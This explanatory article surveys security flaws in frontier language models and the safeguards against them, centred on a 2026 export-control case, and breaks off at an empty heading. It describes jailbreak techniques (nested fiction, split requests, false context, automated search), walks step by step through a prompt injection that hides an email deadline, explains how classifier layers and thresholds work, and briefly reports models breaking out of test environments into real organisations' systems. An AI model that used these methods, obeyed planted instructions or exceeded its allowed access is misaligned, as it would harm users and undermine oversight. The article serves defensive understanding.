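# Security flaws in frontier language models and why governments restrict access because of them

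## What is a security flaw in a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what should follow the text it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train these models on huge collections of data and sell access to them. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks. Such tasks include writing software and searching other people's software for weaknesses.

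Frontier models have security flaws. A user who phrases a request unusually can sometimes get help that the developer meant the model to refuse. An outsider can also plant instructions in a web page or an email, which someone's AI assistant may follow when it reads them.

### The parts of a deployed model

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output fits the examples and corrections it has received. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI model" for the trained parameters and "AI system" for the whole assembly, including the ordinary software and hardware around them.

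Most leading developers keep the weights on servers that they control or rent. Users reach the model only through a chat website, an app, or a channel that lets another program send text and receive text back. The developer adds safeguards, meaning any measures against misuse. Some are in the weights, because training has made the model inclined to decline certain requests. Others are separate, such as safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones), monitoring of accounts, and rules about who may have access at all.

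Many deployed models also use tools. The model writes a command, and ordinary software carries it out, for example by opening a web page, running a program or sending a message. Tools increase the harm a flaw can cause. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the centre's technical director David C advises designers to assume, as a worst case, that an attacker who can steer the model has direct access to every tool it can call.

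A security flaw in a language model is a weakness, either in the deployed model or in the system around it, that an attacker can use. The weakness is in the model's weights if a user can get an answer that training should have suppressed by rewording a question. An email assistant that has permission to forward messages to strangers, but doesn't need it, has a flaw in its system design, which a better model would only partly fix.

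### One model under two names

Developers can release the same model weights with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The accompanying technical document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), describes the two as configurations of one model with the same underlying weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. It lifted the relevant safeguards for Mythos 5, which it released only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

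The gap between the two levels of ability is wide. In one test, Anthropic gave each model a set of known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser and asked for a working exploit, which is code that lets an attacker take advantage of a software weakness. The test left out some of the browser's outer defences. Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic was testing its own products, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also tested early versions of Mythos 5. AISI ranked it above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest fully public model in its comparison, on expert-level cyber tasks.

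So a member of the public who asks Fable 5 for an exploit should get help at the level of Opus 4.8, even though the model behind the classifiers succeeds ten times as often. Anyone who bypassed all of Fable 5's cyber safeguards would in effect have access to Mythos 5. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 again presents them as one model in two forms.

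On 12 June 2026, three days after the original release, the US government put export controls on both models after a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic switched both models off for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier to fix the flaw.

### Flaws in the model and flaws the model finds

Much confusion about that case arises because people use the word "vulnerability" in two senses. NIST's *Software Vulnerability*, an entry in the US standards agency's glossary, defines it as a "security flaw, glitch, or weakness found in software code" that an attacker could exploit. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, defines it more broadly as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or not.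 A way of talking a model out of its restrictions easily fits the CERT/CC definition, because the model's behaviour allows a user to violate the developer's policy on what the model should not do, but it fits the NIST definition badly, since there may be no faulty line of code.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and there is disagreement about whether it counts as a security vulnerability. In April 2025 CERT/CC issued a numbered vulnerability note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose service appeared in the note, replied that the finding was a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability". *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct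 from traditional software flaws.

A model flaw is a weakness in the AI system, whereas a software vulnerability is a bug in ordinary software that an attacker can use. The June case involved both. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one instance the model also wrote code showing how to exploit what it had found.

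The model flaw here is that Fable 5's safeguards let the request through, which was Anthropic's responsibility to fix. The software vulnerabilities were in the programs that the model examined. They existed before anyone typed a prompt, and only the people who maintain those programs can remove them. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, so the jailbreak could still be used on the next program even if every bug in these ones were repaired. A sentence such as "researchers found vulnerabilities using Fable" can therefore describe either a dangerous breach of the model's safeguards or routine software maintenance.

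Fable 5 and Mythos are two names for the same set of weights, which can make accounts of a bypass confusing. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites sources who said Amazon's report showed how to reach portions of the Mythos model that pose a national security threat. Anthropic described a bypass of Fable 5 that reached only routine defensive work. Both accounts can refer to the same prompts, but Anthropic and the sources disagree about how much of the model's ability those prompts opened up.

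### Why a jailbreak is unlike an ordinary bug

An ordinary bug usually has a specific location. In SQL injection, one of the best-known attacks on websites, a site asks for a visitor's name and inserts the reply into a database command. If an attacker enters a fragment of a database command instead of a name, the database executes it, and the attacker can read or alter all the stored data. A programmer can fix this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. After that, no rewording of the attack will work at that spot. NIST's *BF Software Security Concepts* defines a software vulnerability as a chain of weaknesses, each causing the next, that begins with a bug, meaning a defect in the code or its specification. Fixing the bug prevents the rest of the chain.

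As David C explains, a language model makes no internal distinction between instructions and data; it only predicts what comes next from the text so far. This allows prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as concealed text in a job applicant's CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix this as thoroughly as programmers can fix SQL injection. Much of this argument also applies to jailbreaks. The model receives both a developer's rule and a user's attempt to get around it as text, and which one it follows depends on tendencies it acquired in training. Filtering out known bad phrases does little, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

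The two jailbreaks in the CERT/CC note show that an attack may need very little technical skill. In one, the user asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, and then a second scenario inside it where the safety rules do not apply. In the other, the user asks the model how it should *not* reply to a certain request, then alternates between forbidden and innocent questions. CERT/CC listed eight services as affected by the first technique and seven by the second, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and reported that almost identical wording worked on all of them. A coding error in one company's product would not normally appear in its competitors' products unless they shared a component. CERT/CC inferred a systemic weakness, and a plausible cause is that the companies train similar kinds of model in similar ways. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own.

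A jailbreak may also work only some of the time. Models usually choose their words with an element of chance, so a model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. When AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, it found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After roughly two more days, it could extend the jailbreak to tasks in which the model uses tools over many steps. The jailbreak sometimes got through several malicious steps but did not reliably complete a long task. AISI called these interim results from a compressed test. Some exploits for ordinary software are unreliable too, so the difference is one of degree, but the success rate is especially important for understanding a jailbreak.

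Repairs also have success rates. Anthropic says that its new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This figure covers only that technique, not similar ones. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) compares such repairs to a cat-and-mouse game in which developers patch one attack mechanism at a time while many similar routes may remain. The paper predates Fable 5, so it is not evidence about that model's safeguards. However, Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

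Musser and colleagues, whose report came out of an expert workshop in July 2022, trace these difficulties back to training. Flaws arise from the way the training data and the training algorithm interact, which makes them hard to predict before the model is finished, and there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Removing a flaw may not be feasible, and where it is, it may require retraining the model, which is expensive and somewhat lowers the quality of its answers to harmless requests. Separate classifiers have since reduced the expense, because a developer can retrain the classifier and leave the main model alone. The report also concludes that when nobody can remove a weakness completely, organisations will tend to keep systems with known flaws online and try to limit the damage, which still looks right judging by the June case.

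### How much a flaw matters

Jailbreaks vary in how many behaviours they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, so an attacker who wants something else must find another jailbreak. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range of harmful behaviours with one technique, because the attacker does the hard work only once. As of 30 June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

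Developers look for both by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission in order to test it. Red-teamers may use the same methods as criminals, but they have permission and report what they find privately. Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic and the security company Gray Swan offered public rewards for breaking a similar set of safeguards on Opus 4.8. About 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks, and no universal one. Participants could not automate their attacks heavily or rewind a conversation after a block, limits that a real attacker might not face. A red-team exercise that finds nothing shows only that a break takes more effort than the testers spent, not that the system is safe. Anthropic said it expected its own classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

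Uplift is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Even a successful jailbreak may provide little of it. Uplift shrinks as other tools improve, so the same answer can provide high uplift one year and none the next. Anthropic based its defence in June on uplift, saying its own tests showed that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers.

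Requests are even harder to judge when the subject is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. A program's maintainer and an attacker who wants to break in through it can send a model the same code and the same question, and a classifier must rely mostly on the text to tell them apart. Anthropic chose to have Fable 5 block many dual-use cyber requests, including harmless ones, and recommended Opus 4.8 to security professionals for legitimate work. A jailbreak of Fable 5 may therefore unlock only a task that Anthropic would have let a defender do with another of its models.

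## What kinds of flaw can an attacker use?

Attacks differ in what the attacker controls or needs. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and controls the prompt. In a prompt injection, the attacker controls only some material, such as a web page or an email, and waits for another person's assistant to read it. Copying a model requires either its weights or a very large number of its answers. To tamper with a model, an attacker must influence its training, either by slipping material into the training data before release or by retraining a model whose weights are public. An attacker can also use a stolen password, which requires no knowledge of language models.

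These flaws also harm different people. A jailbreak may hurt whoever the attacker targets with the model's answer, prompt injection hurts the user, and copying hurts the developer first.

A model can also cause harm by exceeding its instructions when nobody is attacking it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar called for hearings and a full investigation. Preventing such incidents requires better training and better isolation of tests, since blocking jailbreaks would not have stopped them.

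### Jailbreaks

Most jailbreaks change how a request looks but not what it asks for. The simplest method is to disguise the request by putting it into another language, a cipher or a piece of fiction, as in the nested scenarios that CERT/CC described. A user can also ask plainly but lie about the circumstances, for example by claiming to be a security tester with the owner's permission, and the model usually has no way to check.

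An attacker can split a forbidden request into pieces that are each harmless alone, then put the answers together. A safeguard that judges one message at a time tends to pass every piece. An attacker can also use a long conversation, starting with innocent questions and moving towards the forbidden one in small steps. The model predicts each answer from all the text so far, so its earlier cooperation makes further cooperation more likely.

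Attackers can also automate the search for a request that gets past a model's safeguards. A program sends the model many versions of a request, scores the replies, keeps the versions that came closest to working and alters them again. The attacker doesn't need to know why a version works. Because this method takes many attempts, limiting their number is a real defence.

Real attackers combine these methods. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude's coding tool in attempts to break into about thirty organisations. According to Anthropic, the group used both splitting and false context: it divided the work into small tasks and told the model that it was helping a legitimate security company with defensive tests.

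According to Anthropic, the Fable 5 jailbreak was simpler and amounted to asking the model to read a program's code and point out its flaws (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

Only the developer can fix a jailbreak of a hosted model, by retraining the model or the classifiers around it. The people whom the jailbreak endangers can only secure their own systems, and they may never learn that the jailbreak exists.

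### Prompt injection

A prompt injection needs no access to the victim's account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving an email assistant.

1. The attacker sends the victim what looks like a marketing email. Part of its text addresses the assistant instead of the human reader.
2. The victim asks the assistant to check for urgent messages.
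3. The assistant calls its email tool, and ordinary software returns the contents of the inbox. The attacker's text now sits in the model's input together with the victim's request.
4. The planted text tells the model to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and to leave it out of the summary. The model treats this as part of its task.
5. The model issues the command. The email software carries it out, because the assistant has the victim's permission to manage the inbox.
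6. The assistant gives the victim a normal-looking summary without the deadline.

The last step is especially troubling because most people look only at an agent's final answer. Many products keep a log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these logs are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The victim in the example learns about the attack only after missing the deadline, if at all.

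Agents that write software or browse the web face the same problem. An attacker can plant instructions in a comment in a shared code repository, and an agent asked to fix a bug may follow them and add code that gives the attacker hidden access. A web page can carry instructions in its text, an embedded document or an advertisement. Anthropic notes that a browser agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker could exploit.

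In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read a company's emails and files. A single email with planted instructions could make the assistant leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

The model's developer can reduce the danger by training it to ignore instructions that arrive in documents. Whoever builds the agent can also limit what it may do without asking, and keep text from outsiders away from the part of the system that decides on actions. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that agents need structural defences like these as well as model training. Microsoft built the agent in the Copilot case, so the company could act without waiting for a new model.

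### How often prompt injection works

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes. It drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as email, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, the participant could fill in one piece of outside material and had to make the agent perform a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the action and a separate judge found that the agent's final reply hid what had happened.

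Attacks succeeded at least some of the time against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tool-using agents were the easiest to hijack, at 4.8%, and coding agents the hardest, at 2.5%. More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a test of scientific knowledge correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance.

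These rates depend heavily on how the organisers counted. They divided successes by all attempts, including trial runs that participants never submitted for judging. If they had counted only the 67,634 submissions, the 8,648 successes would have given a rate of nearly 13%. But participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns, and they switched off extended reasoning in most of the models.

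The company Gray Swan ran the contest with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and developers of frontier models, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. These ties are a competing interest, but the participants did not know which model they were attacking, which makes favouritism less likely.

The most worrying result is that an attacker who beats the strongest model can expect to beat many weaker ones with the same attacks. Of 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten a weak model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes of wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

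The success rate for one attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from another Gray Swan test, which used stronger attacks. One attempt succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%. In the public contest, attacks on the same model succeeded only 0.5% of the time.

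An attack's success depends just as much on the setting. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Against an agent that works through a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would pass 85% by the tenth attempt. The measured rate rose much more slowly, so some test cases must have been far harder to break than others.

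Newer models do better on most of these measures, though not all. VentureBeat reports that an automated attacker that adapts to the model's responses succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and in 2.09% with safeguards. Both rates are higher than the zero for Opus 4.6, but either a stronger attacker or a weaker model could explain the difference.

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, has the best recent results against prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.6% for Mythos 5. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the strongest competitor, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus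 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in a separate test of browser agents across 129 scenarios.

Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but it does not show that the problem is gone. A true failure rate of about 2% would be consistent with it, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations. Anthropic published these comparisons, and its own products came out on top. OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic puts the failure rate for Opus 5 at 0.2% per attempt, but even that gives a determined attacker a fair chance against an assistant that reads thousands of outside documents a day.

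### Copying the model

Training a model is expensive, and an attacker can try to get the result without paying for it. The most direct way is to steal the weights, by breaking into the servers that hold them or by recruiting an insider. The thief then has the whole model without the developer's classifiers and account monitoring, and the developer cannot switch the stolen copy off. In the best-known loss of weights, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and within about a week the weights were circulating on the public internet.

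An attacker can distill a model without breaking into any system, by sending it a huge number of questions through ordinary accounts, recording the answers, and training another model to answer in the same way. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when a competitor does it in secret and against the terms of service. The copy is imperfect because it picks up mainly the abilities that the questions covered. It also may not refuse the requests that the original refuses, because the attacker chooses which answers to train on.

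In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with all three, so it has a commercial reason to make the accusation, but it is also the party that holds the account records.

Developers defend against theft with ordinary computer security. They can defend against distillation by verifying customers, limiting each account's queries, and looking for patterns across accounts. None of these measures can undo a copy that already exists, which may help explain why officials worry about who has access to a model even if nobody has yet misused it. However, distillation takes a great many answers, so a few people with brief access could use a model to look for software vulnerabilities but could hardly copy it.

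### Tampering with the model

Models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can therefore publish documents in the hope that a developer will use them as training data. This poisoned data can give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

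In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on far more clean text than the smallest, so the attacker did not need to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made large models harder to attack. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were much smaller than frontier models, so the experiment does not show that 250 documents could plant something dangerous in Fable 5. A real attack would harm the model's later users, and the developer would have to filter its data or retrain.

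Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an attacker can tamper with it more directly, by retraining it on examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. This removes the model's tendency to refuse, so the attacker no longer needs a jailbreak. The retraining costs very little compared with building the model, and no outsider sees it happen.

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one to see how dangerous someone else could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even the retrained model stayed below the level its own policy calls "High". The test was sensible, but it measured what OpenAI could achieve with the methods of that time, and the weights remain available to anyone with better methods.

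A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain. The June 2026 order worked immediately because Anthropic ran both models on systems it controlled. The same order to the publisher of an open-weight model would stop new official downloads but leave every existing copy working.

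### Stolen accounts and other ordinary failures

Some of the most damaging failures are in the controls on who can use a model, rather than in how the model responds to text. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, and restricted it to selected organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

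The people who gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model did not need to be skilled hackers. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had valid credentials, which the group combined with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training company. The Next Web, another technology news site, adds that the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's earlier ones. They reportedly used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems and had found no sign that its own core systems were affected.

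The developer and its contractors can fix a failure like this with familiar measures, such as withdrawing credentials and checking each user's identity, but it can expose more than a jailbreak does. Anthropic protected Mythos Preview mainly by restricting who could use it, and the forum members got around that restriction without tricking the model.

Weak identity checks also let a distiller open thousands of accounts, and they can make a limited restriction impossible to apply. Khawam attributes the worldwide shutdown in June to Anthropic's inability to verify each user's nationality in real time.

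The software and databases around a model have ordinary bugs as well. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with users' chat histories and secret keys in it. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Two years earlier, a bug in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations. In March 2023, long before the Fable 5 case, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It cited the ChatGPT breach, the lack of an age check and other privacy complaints.

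### Did a Chinese group gain access to Mythos?

On 13 June 2026, the day after the US order, Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). He cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter and wrote that it was unclear which organisation this was, how it had gained access and how the White House had found out. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls, which is not a denial that the access took place.

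Other outlets repeated the claim without adding evidence. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) credited Semafor and added the words "if confirmed". Fortune (2026) wrote that the government suspected the group of having already used the jailbreak that Amazon discovered. The updated version of Albergotti's article instead mentions the suspected access and the jailbreak as separate concerns.

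The Washington Post published a more specific account on 15 June, citing two unnamed White House officials. According to a summary of the Post's report in the South Korean newspaper The Dong-Ilbo, *美, 앤스로픽 AI 외국인 차단뒤엔…中연계 의심 韓통신사* (2026), Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations to receive early access to Mythos, and the government approved it. Anthropic then said it had given access to 50 more, without approval and without immediately naming them. When it handed over the names, officials found among them a South Korean telecom company they suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly withdrew the company's access.

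Wired later identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* cites Wired's report that the White House asked Anthropic to remove the carrier and that Anthropic did so immediately, with no threat of export controls at that stage. The evidence of a Chinese connection looks weak from outside. SK Telecom has seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, although its parent group has much larger Chinese interests. The carrier denies any ties to China and says the foreign reports lack verified facts.

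It is fairly well established that US officials distrusted at least one organisation on Anthropic's list. There is no public evidence that a Chinese group used Mythos. SK Telecom may be the "group" that Semafor's source meant, though Tom's Hardware does not say so. If so, Anthropic had granted the access itself, nobody broke in, and the dispute was about whether Anthropic should have asked the government first.

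The claim about China has no support comparable to that for the April incident. Both accounts began with a single unnamed source, but Bloomberg had seen documents about the April incident, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) notes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic also confirmed that it was investigating.

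The table below sets out the flaws by attacker, victim and fixer. Its last column covers orders and requests from governments.

| Flaw | Attacker | Who suffers | Who can fix it | Has it led to a government restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | People whom the user then harms | The developer | Yes: the US order of June 2026 on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Prompt injection | An outsider who plants text | The user, or the user's employer | The developer and whoever builds the agent | No known order against a model |
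| Theft of weights | An intruder or insider | The developer, then anyone the thief targets | The developer, but only before the theft | No known case |
| Distillation | A competitor or a state, through ordinary accounts | The developer | The developer, by checking and limiting accounts | Not by itself; Semafor raised it as a possible danger of Chinese access |
| Poisoned training data | Someone who publishes or supplies data | Later users of the model | The developer, by filtering data or retraining | No known case |
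| Removal of refusals from an open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | People whom the attacker then harms | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | No known order against a model |
| Stolen or misplaced access | An outsider with credentials, or a customer the government distrusts | The developer, and anyone the intruder targets | The developer and its contractors | Yes, by request: the White House had SK Telecom removed. Reports that Chinese access also prompted the June order rest on unnamed sources |
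| Bugs in the surrounding software | Anyone who finds them | Users whose data leaks | Whoever runs the software | In part: Italy's 2023 order on ChatGPT |

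## How do a model's safeguards work, and why do they fail?

No single safeguard on Fable 5 is reliable enough to work alone, so Anthropic combined several, a strategy it calls defence in depth in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026). Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed. It aimed to keep the easy ones narrow, make universal ones very hard to produce, and use monitoring to detect and shut down any attack that got through.

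### One request through the layers

Suppose a user gives Fable 5 the source code of an email server and asks for a working exploit.

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for turning down harmful requests. A fictional setting or a false claim of permission can weaken the model's resulting tendency to refuse. Soon after Fable 5 launched, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic disputed the claim. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the prompts got around the model's conversational refusals but left the separate classifiers working. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* points out that such disputes usually result from different definitions of a jailbreak.

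The classifiers work alongside the model. As the model processes a request, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, that represent the text. Anthropic runs a probe, a very simple classifier, on these activations for all Fable 5 traffic. This adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a second classifier, itself a language model, examines it. The system then blocks the conversation or allows it based on both classifiers' results.

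Some requests look innocent until the model begins to answer, so the classifiers check the output too. Anthropic ran its classifiers on ExploitBench, a test that openly asks a model to build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had typically done a fair amount of work by then.

When the classifier flags a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of a refusal. A harmless user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, and an attacker gains nothing over asking Opus 4.8 directly.

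The last layer works after the conversation is over. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks and respond to them. A request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious next to fifty others from the same account. Anthropic can then suspend the account and use what it learns to improve the classifiers, but it cannot take back an answer the attacker already has. The company admits that the retention rule hurts its standing with customers.

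### What the classifiers should block

After the export controls ended, Anthropic published the four categories that it trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission), writing exploits, finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models would not easily find | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
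| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding software vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The second category includes much of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic blocks it anyway, because a classifier cannot determine from the text who is asking or whether the system's owner gave permission.

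The line between the two dual-use categories is also hard to apply because whether a vulnerability search counts as high-risk depends on whether other models could find the same bug. A classifier has to judge this before anyone knows what the bug is, and the correct answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic has since adopted a simpler rule based on whether the code is source or compiled, which a classifier can detect. Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor, may look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but its classifiers still block the same search in compiled programs, where the searcher is more likely to be an attacker without access to the source.

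A classifier in effect scores each conversation for how dangerous it looks, and the system blocks everything that scores above a threshold set by the developer. A lower threshold gives a larger safety margin. The system then misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

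A large safety margin also means that many jailbreaks only get through requests that are probably harmless and that the system blocks as a precaution. Anthropic calls these minor jailbreaks, and on 30 June it classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgement of what is harmless, and Anthropic had an interest in classifying the jailbreaks as minor.

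Users quickly noticed the margin. The filters were "almost certainly stricter than any other frontier model", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. In June, a tester who publishes as seconds0 put 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. The test doesn't establish the block rate for harmless requests overall, because it was small, self-published and done at one point in time, and exam questions aren't typical traffic. Anthropic can shrink a margin without retraining the main model. According to its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, a later update made the biology classifier trigger on many fewer harmless requests than at launch.

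### Why rare misuse makes filtering costly

Nearly all users of a popular model are harmless, so even a small error rate affects far more harmless users than attackers. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 99 malicious requests and about 200,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 2,000 blocked requests comes from an attacker.

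Catching every malicious request would hardly change the ratio of malicious to harmless requests among those blocked. For even half of the blocked requests to be malicious, the service would have to cut its false positive rate from 2% to about 0.001%.

Some real classifiers have much lower error rates than 2%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's 2025 system refused 0.38% of real traffic and that its replacement flagged 0.05%. On 10 million requests a day, those rates would block about 38,000 and 5,000 requests. Both systems guard against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, topics that few harmless users raise. Cybersecurity is harder to filter, because ordinary programming involves finding and fixing the same bugs that attackers look for.

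Cost is the other constraint, since a good classifier is itself a fairly large language model. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by putting a cheaper classifier in front of the good one. In one version, the cheaper classifier cost about a third as much to run as the better one and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic, so the pair cost about 43% as much as running the better classifier on everything. The cheaper classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because it only sends conversations on for a closer look.

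### Why repeated tries favour the attacker

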